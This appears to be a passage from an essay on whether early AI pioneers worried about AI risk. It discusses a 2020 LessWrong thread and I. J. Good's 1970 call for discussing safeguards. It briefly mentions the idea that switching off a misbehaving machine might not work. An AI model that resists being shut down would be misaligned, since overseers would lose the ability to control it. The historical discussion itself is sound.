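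The dispute came up on LessWrong in 2020, in the question *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*. The person asking saw no obvious reason why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. One reply named Turing, Good, Minsky and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as people who had discussed the risks. The person replying had no quotations to hand and wasn't sure whether they had discussed the risks in depth or just mentioned them in a speech, which the pets remark would not have settled.

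Another person on the thread thought that risk had perhaps always taken up about the same share of writing on AI, and that there was now roughly a thousand times as much writing. If so, the early silence is less surprising than Bostrom thought. If one work in 500 dealt with risk, for example, a field with only a few hundred works might contain one discussion of it or none, even if its members were no more careless than later researchers.

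A third reply suggested that the danger seemed less real before computer networks, when people could imagine pulling the plug on a machine that misbehaved. Most people may well have felt that way, but in 1970 both the Life article and Good gave reasons why pulling the plug might not work, even without a network. Good also wrote that year that it was not too early to start an association to consider ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. As evidence that someone of that generation gave the matter serious thought, his proposal is much better than a joke about pets.
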